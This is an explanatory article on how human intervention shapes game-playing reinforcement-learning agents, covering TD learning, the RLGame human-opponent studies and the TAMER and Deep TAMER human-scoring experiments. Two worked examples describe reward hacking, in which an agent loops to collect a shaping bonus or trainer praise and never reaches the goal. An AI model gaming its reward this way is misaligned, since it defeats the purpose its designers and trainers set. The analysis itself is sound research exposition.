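# How human intervention during reinforcement learning changes what game-playing agents learn

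## How game agents learn and where a person can step in

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Games suit it well because the rules are fixed, the score is clear and a computer can easily play many rounds. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the specialist agents this work produced, most of them built for a single game, from Atari games through Go and chess to StarCraft II and Dota 2. Researchers now also try general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on unfamiliar games without instructions.

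Without human intervention, the agent plays, the game returns a score, and an algorithm adjusts the agent. In practice, people have often intervened by playing against agents, showing them how to play, rating their moves, and taking over the controls. An intervention is any human act that changes training while it is under way. Recordings of human play collected before training are not interventions by this definition, but they feed into the same learning rules.

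### A game on twelve squares

A simple example game has a board with four columns, A to D, and three rows, 1 to 3. A counter starts in the bottom left corner, A1. Treasure lies in the top right corner, D3, with a pit just below it in D2. Each turn the agent moves the counter one square up, down, left or right. Reaching the treasure gives a reward of +1 and falling into the pit gives −1. Either one ends the round, and every other move gives no reward.

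The state is the situation in which the agent chooses, here the square the counter is on. An action is one of the four moves. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance, as in "in A1, go up nine times in ten".

Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Each reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ, set here at 0.9, once for every move before the one that earns it. The shortest route from the start to the treasure takes five moves, so it is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A nine-move route is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The value function is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward from a state, V(s), or from taking an action in that state, Q(s, a).

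At first the estimates are useless, and the agent has to improve them by trying moves, which is called exploration. A common method is to play the best-looking move most of the time and a random one occasionally. Without the random moves, an agent that had found the nine-move route by chance might never find the shorter one.

Temporal-difference learning improves the estimates after every single move, without waiting for the round to end:

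V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the old state, s′ the new one, r the reward for the move and α the learning rate, which sets how far each experience shifts the estimate. Suppose the counter moves from B3 to C3, next to the treasure. The agent's estimate for B3 is 0.2 and for C3 it is 0.8. The move earns no reward, so the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is 0.52 above the old estimate. With α at 0.5, the agent raises its estimate for B3 by half that difference, to 0.46. Over many rounds the estimate will approach 0.9, the correct value for a square two good moves from the treasure.

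The value of the treasure spreads backwards in this way, one square at a time, but only after the agent has found the treasure. With twelve squares, the agent soon finds it by accident. In a game that gives a reward only after hundreds of correct moves, the agent may never reach the reward by itself, which is one reason to bring in a person.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two versions of this rule that keep a value for each action. They differ in which value they use for the next state. Say the counter moves from B2 to C2, where the agent rates going up at 0.8 and going right, into the pit, at −1. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in C2, so its target is 0.72 whatever the agent does next. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent chooses next. If that is a random step into the pit, the target is −0.9, and the estimate for moving to C2 drops. An agent that explores therefore learns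 to keep away from the pit under Sarsa, while under Q-learning it learns what the route would be worth if it never made a random move.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making the actions the agent took in a round that went well more probable. Actor-critic methods add a value function, whose temporal-difference error sets the size and direction of each adjustment.

A table can hold the values for twelve squares, but most games have too many states. In *Let's Do the Time Warp Again*, Burn, Crabbe and Hwa (2021) count 224 possible positions for the frog alone in the arcade game Frogger, along with more than twenty moving objects. Researchers therefore use neural networks, which use the states an agent has met to estimate values or action probabilities for states it hasn't. The drawback is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill as a network trains on new experience.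 Changing a table's entry for C3 doesn't affect A1, but changing a network's weights shifts its output for many states at once, so hours of practice beside the pit can make the agent worse at the opening moves.

Games for two or more players also need opponents. In self-play, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) review in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents get better as it does. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a reward for winning is enough to produce strong play when one side's gain is the other's loss. When players have to coordinate, however, self-play can settle on conventions that work between copies of the agent but fail with people.

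### Where a person can step in

*Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) identifies four places where advice can enter the learning process: the reward, the value function, the policy, and the choice of a single move. Other kinds of human input change the agent's training data, its starting point, or a penalty on its behaviour.

A person can become the agent's opponent in the twelve-square game by moving the pit one square each turn. This changes only the data the agent learns from, not its update rule. The states and results it sees now depend on the person's habits, including bad ones. People played as opponents in RLGame, a small board game from the 2000s.

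A demonstrator supplies recordings of play. These are usually used for imitation learning, which trains a policy to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. If people in C2 went up nine times in ten, the policy should learn to give "up" a probability of about 0.9. That policy can be the finished product or the starting point for reinforcement learning. Demonstrations can also enter the learning rule itself, through an extra term that pushes the value of the demonstrated action above the values of the other actions. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) mentions both uses and cites the StarCraft II agent AlphaStar as an example of self-play that began from an imitation policy.

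A well-known weakness of imitation is distribution shift, the gap between the situations in the training data and those the agent later meets. Careful players never enter D1, beneath the pit, so the recordings don't show how to leave it. If the agent ends up there after a single mistake, it has to guess its next move, and its errors accumulate. Covering more situations takes more recordings, which people are slow to make.

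An adviser states which action is right or wrong, or gives a rule, such as "never step towards the pit from the square beside it". According to Najar and Chetouani, the first working system of this kind was a card-playing program from 1981, whose users wrote their rules as computer code. Where the advice enters the learning process matters as much as its content. If it only influences the next move, the agent still judges the outcome by the game's own reward, so bad advice should lose its influence over time. If it adds to the reward, following the advice becomes part of the agent's goal, even when the advice is bad.

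A scorer gives evaluative feedback, praise or criticism of what the agent has just done. The simplest treatment adds a number to the game's reward. Return to the move from B3 to C3 and suppose a spectator rewards it with 0.5. The target rises from 0.72 to 1.22 and the new estimate for B3 is 0.71 instead of 0.46. Learning has sped up, but the target now exceeds anything the game can pay from that square. Some systems deal with this by fitting a model to the person's scores and shrinking its weight as training goes on:

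R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a)

where R is the game's reward, Ĥ the predicted human score and β a weight that declines. Najar and Chetouani give this form in describing work that grew out of TAMER, a framework for training agents by human scoring.

A person can compare two short clips of play and choose the better one, which is easier than scoring them. A reward model is a network that learns from these judgements to predict reward, and the agent then maximises the predicted reward. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that writing down a valid reward can be as hard as solving the problem itself, which is the argument for estimating one from human judgements instead.

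Any reward that people supply, by hand or through a model, is open to reward hacking, in which the agent scores highly on the reward given without doing what the person wanted. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.3 each time the counter enters C3 from another square, to draw it towards the treasure. An agent in C3 can now take the treasure, worth 1, and end the round, but it will instead shuttle between C3 and B3 for ever, because that is worth about 1.42 after discounting.

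One guard against this is a human reference policy, a policy that imitates people and serves as an anchor: the learner pays a penalty for departing from it. A common objective is

expected reward − λ Σ π(a) ln [ π(a) / τ(a) ]

where π is the learner's policy, τ the reference policy and the sum, over all actions, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities lie. If people in C2 go up with probability 0.8 and left with 0.2, a learner that does the same has a divergence of zero. One that splits its moves evenly has 0.22, and one that goes left nine times in ten has 1.15. The weight λ sets how much this matters. As *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains, a large λ keeps the agent close to human play almost regardless of reward. The penalty has a second use, in games where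 an agent needs to fit in with human partners.

Blocking and takeover are the strictest forms of intervention, and both change the action carried out. In blocking, a person or a stand-in program replaces the agent's chosen action with a safe one before it takes effect. For example, the agent in C2 picks "right", but the counter moves up instead. What the agent learns then depends largely on which action the system records as leading to the safe outcome. If it records "right", the agent learns that walking into the pit is safe. If it records "up", the agent learns nothing about "right" unless the designers add a penalty for the attempt.

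In takeover, a person plays in the agent's place for part of the game. The system of Burn and colleagues lets a teacher pause Frogger, rewind to the moment before a mistake and play on from there, while ordinary Q-learning runs on the teacher's moves. Since people tend to step in when the agent is already in trouble, takeovers can supply situations that recordings of good play leave out. But *OHP-RL* (2026), a robotics paper, notes that the rescuers' actions can be poor. Also, if a rescuer always acts in C2, Sarsa learns the value of C2 for an agent with a rescuer, which is too high once the person stops stepping in.

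A designer of training situations changes where the agent practises, without changing the reward or the moves. If rounds start in C3, then in B3, then further back, the agent can reach the treasure from the start. Burn and colleagues suspect that this role needs someone who understands both the game and the learning algorithm.

The roles differ in how much information they give the agent and how much work they require. Praise doesn't identify the right move, so the agent still has to find it. An instructor names the move, and a demonstrator has to make it. To save labour, some researchers train a second policy to imitate the teacher and use it in situations where the teacher has given no guidance. *CueLearner* (2025) reports this approach for demonstrations, advice and scores.

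### Measuring what the person changed

The obvious measure of an agent is its final strength, meaning how well it plays once training has levelled off. Speed of learning is a separate measure, since two agents may both end up taking the five-move route, one after 200 rounds and the other after 2,000. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend looking at the whole learning curve, because a short experiment measures early learning and a long one measures the final level. They note that shortening experiments on Atari games dramatically changes the ranking of algorithms.

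A comparison of training methods should also report how much human time each one used, in hours or in the number of moves on which a person gave help. A small gain in strength is more practical if it takes ten minutes of help than if it takes a month. The comparison should also describe how the agents behave, because a table of win rates doesn't show this. Two agents with the same score may take different routes, one may know a single route and the other six, and one may fall into the pit far more often.

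A fair test needs a comparison run that uses the same algorithm without the person and has well-tuned settings. Patterson and colleagues found that a standard algorithm looked far worse than a new one on a simulated moon-landing task, but did much better once they adjusted its settings for that task. Researchers know their own method best and tune it most. Both runs should also get the same amount of computing, and training should be measured in moves rather than rounds, because one agent may spend 9,999 moves exploring in its first round while another finds the goal in 100. Moves that the person played also count as experience.

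A single training run proves little about how well a method works. Patterson and colleagues trained many copies of one agent on a small navigation task and found that about 5 percent failed badly. A sample of ten runs has roughly a 60 percent chance of including none of these failures, which would make the method look better and more consistent than it is. In that case, about 30 runs gave a reliable average. Studies with human trainers must also account for differences between people, so thirty runs with one trainer are weak evidence about trainers in general.

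The test also needs an opponent from outside the training. An agent wins about half its games against a copy of itself, however strong or weak it is. If it beats the person who trained it, it may only have learned that person's habits. Testing each player against one that moves at random is an easy extra check on whether any of them plays better than chance.

All this is expensive with real people, so many studies use programs instead. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) defend this practice for early development in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*. A simulated adviser is cheap, does not tire, and does not carry lessons from one experiment into the next. Researchers usually start with an adviser that gives optimal advice, then deliberately make it wrong, unavailable or uninformed some of the time, as in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive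 Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

Real people make messier mistakes. Bignold and colleagues list late feedback that gets applied to the wrong move, a bias towards praise or criticism, silence about parts of the game the adviser doesn't know, and aims that change during a session. Najar and Chetouani write that people who can only score past moves also use those scores to hint at future ones, which violates the assumption behind the learning rule. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) warns that artificial noise may never capture the mistakes real users make.

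How much this matters for the result is less clear. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight volunteers often gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour that had earned similar rewards, while simulated raters did not. Yet agents trained on the two kinds of rating differed only slightly, although this evidence comes from one method and a small group of people. A simulated adviser also has to get its knowledge from an existing solution, so researchers cannot use one to find out what a person would add in a game that no program yet plays well.

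## People as opponents in a self-play board game: RLGame, 2001 to 2009

From 2001, Dimitris Kalles, a computer scientist at the Hellenic Open University in Patras, and several colleagues used a two-player strategy game called RLGame to study how programs learn to play. Two programs played each other thousands of times, and occasionally a person played a few games against one of them. The people gave no scores or advice, so anything the programs learned from them came from their moves.

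### The game and its learner

White starts from the bottom left corner of a square board and Black from the top right. In the version that Kalles and Fykouras (2009) describe in *Examples as Interaction*, the board is 8 × 8 squares, each corner base is 2 × 2, and each side has ten pawns. A player wins by getting one pawn into the enemy base or eliminating all the enemy's pawns. On each turn a player moves one pawn one square up, down, left or right onto an empty square. The base counts as a single square, so a pawn can leave it for any free square along its edge. The shortest trip from one base to the other takes ten moves.

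A pawn may not move closer to home, with distance measured as the larger of its horizontal and vertical distances. For example, a pawn five columns across and two rows up is at distance five. It can't step back to the fourth column, but it can move up and down the fifth, because the larger number stays at five. Two aimless players can therefore move their pawns back and forth for hundreds of moves, and in these experiments they often did.

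A pawn with no legal move leaves the board, so players capture pawns by blocking all their moves. If every square next to a base is occupied, the pawns still inside it are lost too.

Kiourt, Kalles and Kanellopoulos (2018), in *How game complexity affects the playing behavior of synthetic agents*, calculate that this version has at most 7.2 × 10²⁰ positions. A little over a third of the positions they sampled passed a legality check. There are still far too many for a table, so the learner uses neural networks, one for White and one for Black. In self-play, therefore, two separate learners improve against each other.

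Each network takes in 66 numbers, most of them describing the board after a possible move, and returns an estimate of the chance of winning. The program plays the best-rated move 90 percent of the time and a random one otherwise. It updates the estimates with TD(0.5), a form of temporal-difference learning that also corrects the estimates for earlier moves, halving the correction with each step back. In a ten-move win, the first move gets 1/512 as much credit as the last.

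A similar method had already worked in backgammon, where the program TD-Gammon played almost as well as world champions after 1.5 million games against itself. *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* hypothesizes that this success came from the dynamics of backgammon and of the training set-up rather than from the learning algorithm. RLGame has no dice to put players in unfamiliar positions. Kalles compared the human games to dice, as something that disturbs the learning process.

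The first RLGame study, in 2001, involved no human players and found that self-play left White and Black about equally likely to win. Kalles and Ntoutsi (2002) then added human games in *Interactive verification of game design and playing strategies*. They used selected games to illustrate the effect of playing against people, and Kalles later said the evidence that human opponents produced stronger programs was preliminary.

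### Fifty human games among 50,000

In 2006, Kalles reported a systematic study of eight training runs in *On Measuring the Impact of Human Actions in the Machine Learning*. Each run had 50,000 self-play games, in five stages of 10,000. In six of the runs, a person also played ten games per stage, or 50 per run.

The person always played White. White's network therefore learned from the person's moves as demonstrations, while Black's network played against the person, choosing its own moves and learning from what happened next.

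The person played White and followed one of three scripts. In the basic script, White moved up the board from its base and then right, into the side of Black's base. In a milder script, White let Black win five games before returning to that route. In the mildest, White wandered and let Black win all ten games so that Black could find a path to White's base.

White's network later overwhelmed Black's under all three scripts. Black improved only when the person lost on purpose, and even then the only sign of improvement was that White needed more moves to win. A few human wins seemed to be enough for White's network to learn the winning route and keep using it in self-play.

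Kalles also varied the reward. A win always earned 100 and a loss −100. The original scheme added 2 points for threatening to enter the enemy base on the next move, and up to 1 point for a lead in pawns. Dropping the threat bonus gave an erratic run, with a sharp reversal in the fourth stage. Raising the maximum for a pawn lead from 1 to 100 helped Black hold out longer, and Kalles kept that scheme for later work, reasoning that a player who loses many pawns and captures none is about to lose the game. But the scheme makes a large lead in pawns worth as much as a victory, so a learner could in principle do well by capturing pawns instead of heading for the enemy base.

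### Knowledge inertia

Kalles used the remaining runs to test whether the timing of human play matters. Kalles trained a pair of networks on 50,000 games of self-play alone, then continued the training in two ways. White's early lead shrank over another 50,000 games of pure self-play, but it grew at once when the second 50,000 included 50 human games.

Kalles then compared this late-taught player with an early-taught one, which had played against the same human script from its first stage, with no self-play beforehand. A "player" here is a White network and a Black network that trained together. Kalles had each player's White network play 1,000 games against the other player's Black network. The early-taught White won 715 to 285, and the late-taught White won 530 to 470. Overall, the early-taught player won 1,185 games to 815, although it had trained on half as many self-play games.

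Kalles calls this "knowledge inertia". After long self-play, the networks had settled into inefficient ways of playing, and 50 human games were too few to change that. Kalles suggests that without human intervention the two sides would probably have reached an uninteresting equilibrium.

The late-taught player had its self-play earlier, but it also had more of it. The extra self-play could explain the result regardless of order, if long self-play makes these networks worse whenever it happens. A study could separate the two explanations by giving both players equal amounts of self-play and human play in opposite orders. Kalles trained such a pair for a follow-up study, but used the matches in that study mainly to examine the link between speed and winning.

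Kalles also repeated the runs with stages of 1,000 self-play games instead of 10,000, keeping the 50 human games. He then played the old and new players against each other. The table gives White's wins in each set of 1,000 games.

| White player | vs early-taught Black, long stages | vs early-taught Black, short stages | vs late-taught Black, long stages | vs late-taught Black, short stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
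| Early-taught, long stages | – | 578 | 715 | 660 |
| Early-taught, short stages | 642 | – | 387 | 426 |
| Late-taught, long stages | 530 | 67 | – | 61 |
| Late-taught, short stages | 651 | 109 | 530 | – |

Across both colours, the early-taught player with short stages won 3,701 of its 6,000 games, the most of the four. The late-taught player with long stages, which had by far the most self-play, won the fewest, 2,026. The other two each won just over half. Early teaching beat late teaching at both stage lengths, and whether teaching came early or late, the player with a tenth of the self-play beat the one with more. Kalles concluded that long stretches of self-play dilute what the networks learn from a person.

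A thousand games are plenty for comparing two particular pairs of networks, since luck alone would seldom shift the score by more than about 30 wins. But each player seems to come from a single training run, so we can't tell how much the networks would have differed if Kalles had repeated the training. Kalles also conceded that the settings of the learning algorithm or the network might explain some of the inefficiency in the long runs. Kiourt and colleagues later found that which settings work well in RLGame depends on the size of the board.

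There is a bigger gap in the evidence for the paper's main claim, that human play measurably improves the programs. All four players in the table had 50 human games. The ideal comparison for the late-taught player would have been the player with 100,000 self-play games and no human ones, but it does not appear in these matches. The matches show that the timing and dilution of human games may matter, but not how much better any of these players was than one that had played no human games.

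### The tutored player's opponent improves

With short stages, the human games seemed to mainly help Black, the side the person had been beating. The two Black networks from short-stage runs won 2,246 and 1,853 of their 3,000 games in the table, while those from long-stage runs won 1,177 and 1,368.

According to Kalles, a person who always wins as White keeps the action close to Black's base. Black's losses then cover only a small range of positions, which its network can learn well, and it soon learns to defend. Once the person leaves, a weaker network chooses White's moves and Black beats it easily. This should happen most when White has spent a long time in self-play, and it did. The late-taught White from the long run won only 67 and 61 games out of 1,000 against the short-stage Blacks.

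Defence alone can't explain Black's wins, though. They took an average of 47 and 22 moves in those two matches, and a player that only defended would win slowly. Either Black had also learned to attack, or White had left its own base open. The second is plausible because a White network that learned from a person's easy wins had little practice at defending.

A later experiment replaced the person with a minimax program, which searches several moves ahead, assuming the opponent will make the best reply. According to Kalles and Fykouras, the minimax tutor played White and in effect trained Black by forcing it to lose. Once White played without the tutor, Black overwhelmed it, and White had to adapt quickly. Kalles and Fykouras called this the pendulum effect. In *A Pendulum Effect of Expert Playing in Games*, Kalles and Kanellopoulos (2014) argue that the best sign of an effective tutor is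 that the tutored player's opponent improves.

If so, anyone who judged the human games by White's win rate alone could conclude that the teaching had failed. But a match between White and Black can't distinguish a stronger Black from a weaker White, because either one lowers White's win rate. Telling them apart would require testing against a fixed opponent from outside the training.

### How many human games are enough

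Since shortening the self-play had helped, Kalles next tried reducing the human play. *Player co-modelling in a strategy board game* (2008) kept each stage at 1,000 self-play games and cut the human games from ten per stage to one, so five stages took five human games instead of 50. The tournament had four players. Two were the short-stage players from the 2006 study, and Kalles reused the result of their earlier match.

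| Human games | When they began | Self-play games | Games won out of 6,000 | Average moves per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | From the start | 5,000 | 3,503 | 284 |
| 50 | After 5,000 self-play games | 10,000 | 3,356 | 286 |
| 5 | From the start | 5,000 | 2,387 | 438 |
| 5 | After 5,000 self-play games | 10,000 | 2,754 | 375 |

Kalles called the results with one human game per 1,000 abysmal, and concluded that no real learning takes place below some minimum of human involvement. When the two players with five human games met, their games lasted an average of 657 moves with one pairing of colours and 380 with the other. Ten moves are enough to win on an 8 × 8 board, so both sides were mostly moving aimlessly.

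The head-to-head scores show a smaller difference than that conclusion suggests. Among players taught from the start, those with 50 human games beat those with five by only 1,022 to 978, a margin that luck could easily produce. Among those taught after self-play, the margin was clearer, at 1,153 to 847. Much of the overall gap came from one match, in which the White network taught with 50 human games after self-play beat the Black network taught with five from the start, 917 to 83.

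It is also unclear whether density was the problem. The long-stage players of 2006 had ten human games per 10,000 self-play games, the same one-in-a-thousand rate that supposedly failed here. Yet the one taught from the start lost only narrowly, by 936 to 1,064, to a counterpart that had the same 50 human games at ten times the density. The players that did badly in 2008 had fewer human games in total, as well as fewer per stage, so five games may have been too few.

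Kalles advised placing human games at "checkpoints", close enough together that the networks don't forget the lesson and far enough apart that lessons don't overlap. The aim was to save human time, although the 50 games took up only a small part of it. In the 2006 study, the computing took about a month on a fast desktop machine, and processing and choosing the results took roughly twice as much human labour.

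In the tournament, players that won more games also tended to win them faster, although they were not rewarded for speed. Kalles took this as a sign that fast play had emerged by itself and could serve as a measure of quality. The table shows this association, but the networks had some help in learning to play fast. The person's basic script went straight for Black's base, so White's network had seen short wins from the start. TD(0.5) also gives more credit to the opening moves of a short win than to those of a long one, which may have made direct routes easier to learn.

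Because the human players followed scripts, these results are only limited evidence about people as teachers. Someone who moves up and then right in every game adds little that a simple program couldn't. The 2008 study also tried a broader script with eight roughly parallel routes across the board and two freer games through the centre. Kalles thought this gave self-play many more useful paths to explore. *Toward an Ideal Trainer* (Epstein, 1994), an earlier study of game-playing programs, also recommends a wide variety of training experience, against play at many levels. Epstein found that random variety was unreliable preparation, so RLGame's 10 percent of random moves were probably a poor substitute for varied opponents.

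### Merging the lessons of 32 teachers

Kalles and Fykouras went further and recruited people who could play as they liked. Twenty pupils aged about 13 and twelve teachers at their school each played 40 games as White against a fresh pair of networks. Games took one and a half to nearly three minutes, so each person played for between one and two hours. The researchers asked everyone to beat the computer and to teach it, with the emphasis on winning. The pupils were keen, but some teachers refused to take part. The teachers' main worry was that the experiment was a hidden test of their own teaching.

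The volunteers had no set strategy to follow, but most seem to have chosen much the same one, racing for Black's base. Seventeen of the pupils and eleven of the teachers averaged fewer than 13 moves per game, close to the minimum of ten. Racing is a good way to win, but it exposes the agent to only a narrow range of play.

In one tournament, the researchers played the resulting networks against each other and restored them to their original state after each match. The White network that won the teachers' final won 785 of its 1,000 games, in an average of ten moves. It had learned the direct route well, and its opponent's Black network had not learned to block that route, although it had also trained against a human White. Training against a person therefore does not always produce the pendulum effect. The effect did seem to appear in the pupils' final, where Black won most of the games regardless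 of which finalist's network played Black.

The aim of a second tournament was to merge what different people had taught. The winner of each match advanced to the next round and kept the changes that play had made to its networks. By the end, the champion had trained against networks that several other people had taught. Nothing combined the networks directly, so a loser's knowledge could reach the champion only through the moves the loser played.

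The merged pupil player won its final by 1,888 games to 112. It then played the 20 original pupil players, beating 12 and losing heavily to the other eight. The merged teacher player lost to all 12 original teacher players, and only two of those matches were close. An agent could evidently beat one opponent by a wide margin and still lose to networks whose only training was 40 games against a 13-year-old.

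Kalles and Fykouras blame the networks' immaturity. They argue that each person had shown the networks only a small part of the game, so each network had reliable values for only a few positions. Combining this partial knowledge caused confusion, and matches of 1,000 games were too short to resolve it. Useful lessons also fade unless something reinforces them from time to time.

They tested the point about length by giving the merged teacher player another 10,000 games of self-play. It then beat its earlier self by 1,314 to 686. Before the extra training, it had lost to the merged pupil player by 913 to 1,087, and afterwards it won by 1,048 to 952. They treat this as a reversal, but its share of wins rose only from 46 to 52 percent. They report no rematch against the 12 original teacher players, so it is unclear whether the extra training made the merger a success. No single teacher's player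 got the same 10,000 extra games either, so the gain may have had nothing to do with merging.

More self-play is an odd remedy, since the 2006 study found that long self-play weakened what agents had learned from people. A follow-up, *Time Does Not Always Buy Quality in Co-evolutionary Learning* (Kalles and Fykouras, 2010), reports that merging usually weakened earlier learning and that self-play could stop improving while play was still uninteresting.

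Forgetting would explain the results at least as well as immaturity would. All the human games came before the tournament. Each network then played 1,000 more games in a single round, 25 times as many as its human teacher had played, and the winner went on to further rounds. Kalles warned against this arrangement in his advice on checkpoints.

Merging did work with minimax tutors. The researchers trained five players with tutors that looked between one and nine moves ahead, then merged them in the same kind of tournament. The resulting player beat all five of its sources, four of them comfortably. It also beat the merged pupil player by 1,159 games to 838 and the merged teacher player by 1,337 to 663. This fits the idea that better-trained players merge better. But the five tutors used the same method and differed only in how far ahead they looked, so their lessons may have conflicted less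 than those of a dozen different people. The tournament was also shorter because it had only five players, which left less time for forgetting.

*Social learning methods in board game agents* compared self-play with training in round-robin and modified Swiss tournaments, in which agents meet a range of opponents and don't drop out after a loss. The tournaments produced more robust agents than self-play did, so training against many opponents isn't harmful in itself. RLGame's knockout format may have failed partly because it matched the champion against one opponent at a time and discarded the losers.

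The minimax-trained White won 989 of its 1,000 games against the merged pupils' Black, in an average of 11 moves. A Black network that had trained on 40 human games and then won a tournament couldn't stop a pawn from moving almost straight into its base. Kalles and Fykouras acknowledge that the game was not yet challenging for people, and that any reasonable human counted as an expert by comparison. They suggest testing future players against a fixed minimax or scripted opponent. Without that test, the results only compare weak players with one another and don't show how far any of them had progressed towards competent play.

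## People scoring the agent's moves: Tetris and Bowling

The people who trained RLGame's networks had to play the game themselves, but judging a move is often easier than making one and requires no skill at the controls. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) let people train an agent by watching it play and pressing one key for praise or another for criticism. An agent trained with their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns only from the person's feedback, not from the game's score.

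### How TAMER learns from key presses

The agent has a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the score the trainer would give for action a in state s. At each step, the program checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since the last step. If so, it compares the trainer's score with the prediction and adjusts the model to reduce the error. If not, it leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped scoring. It then predicts a score for every possible action and plays the one with the highest score.

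Most reinforcement learners add up future rewards, but a TAMER agent considers only the next score, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. Knox and Stone argue that the trainer already considers a move's long-term effects when scoring it, so the agent only has to predict the score. For example, a good Tetris player will criticise a move that covers a hole, even if the hole does no harm until much later.

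The agent makes no random moves. If the trainer keeps criticising its top-rated move, that move's predicted score drops below another's, and the agent tries the other move. Knox and Stone note that this isn't enough exploration when there are good moves the trainer doesn't know about.

In Tetris, the agent decides where each falling piece will land. It makes less than one decision per second, so the trainer's key press clearly applies to the last piece. In faster games, the agent makes several moves before the trainer can react, so TAMER assumes a probability distribution for the delay and gives each recent move a share of the score equal to the probability that the trainer meant that move.

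Knox and Stone tested this on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. The car takes a new action about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the trainer presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, since nobody reacts that fast. The action before it gets 25 percent of the credit, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each.

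### Tetris: quick gains and a low ceiling

After two practice runs each, nine people trained Tetris agents that cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. Knox and Stone compared this average with published results for programs that learned from the game's score.

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Best average | Games needed for best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
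| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | About 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The last two methods generate many players and keep the best, rather than estimating values. This takes thousands of games, but the resulting agents cleared several thousand times as many lines as TAMER's.

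Measuring practice by the number of games slightly favors TAMER, because better players have longer games. On a standard board ten squares wide, clearing 66 lines takes at least 165 pieces, while a poor player's game may end after a few dozen. Even so, the other methods needed far more practice. TAMER's peak performance was low because most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, when they didn't think they could improve the agent any further, and its policy was fixed from then on.

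Mountain Car offers a fairer comparison, since Knox and Stone ran the competing algorithm, Sarsa, themselves and tuned it carefully. They tuned one version to do well over three rounds and another over 20. On average, agents with human trainers beat the three-round version throughout, but beat the 20-round version only for the first five rounds. Agents taught by the five best trainers beat both versions, while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-round version.

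In Tetris, agents' scores varied greatly from trainer to trainer. Knox, Glass and colleagues later studied 79 students who trained TAMER agents under slightly different conditions (*How humans teach agents*). After about 720 pieces, 47 of the agents cleared more than 100 lines per game and 23 cleared at most one. Hardly any fell in between, so an average score would be far from what almost every agent achieved.

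### Bowling from the screen

TAMER's Tetris model was a weighted sum of measurements of the board, which is too simple to learn from raw pixels. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced that model with a neural network and tested the network on the Atari game Bowling. The player moves a character into position, releases the ball and can make it curve once on the way to the pins. The agent chose one of four actions about 20 times a second, based on the two latest screen images, which together contain 51,200 numbers.

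A person can't give enough feedback to train a large network from scratch. The researchers trained part of the network beforehand, without human help, to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers. They froze that part, so only the small remaining part had to learn from the trainer. They also stored the trainer's scores, usually about 1,000 per session, and reused them many times.

Nine trainers each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after 7 minutes and an expert human player from an earlier study after 15 minutes. Six of the nine trainers ended up with an agent that bowled better than they did. The original TAMER and two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes. At the time, several such deep learning algorithms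 had scored only 35 to 70 points out of 270, even after days of training.

The Bowling trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the actions that mattered, so to some extent they were passing on the game's own score. Deep TAMER spread each trainer score over roughly the last four seconds of play, and agents did worse when the researchers assumed much shorter delays. Part of the gain may therefore have come from telling the program which few seconds to credit, rather than from human judgement. Replacing the trainer with an automatic count of the pins, while keeping the rest of the system, would have helped test this.

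### Why praise is not ordinary reward

A discount factor of 0 is unusual, since designers who write a reward function rarely set it below 0.9. But when the rewards are human scores, a factor that high can let praise trap the agent in a loop, as the bonus for entering C3 did in the twelve-square game.

Suppose an agent is three steps from a goal, and reaching the goal ends the round. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step back. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight to the goal is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Stepping forward and back for ever is worth 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.66 + …, which adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.81), or 5.26. When the agent is one step from the goal, taking that step is worth 1 and turning back to start the loop is worth 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74, so an agent that maximises this reward will never reach the goal.

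With a discount factor of 0, the agent compares only the next scores, 1 and 0, and walks to the goal. In this example, it avoids the goal when the factor is above about 0.62.

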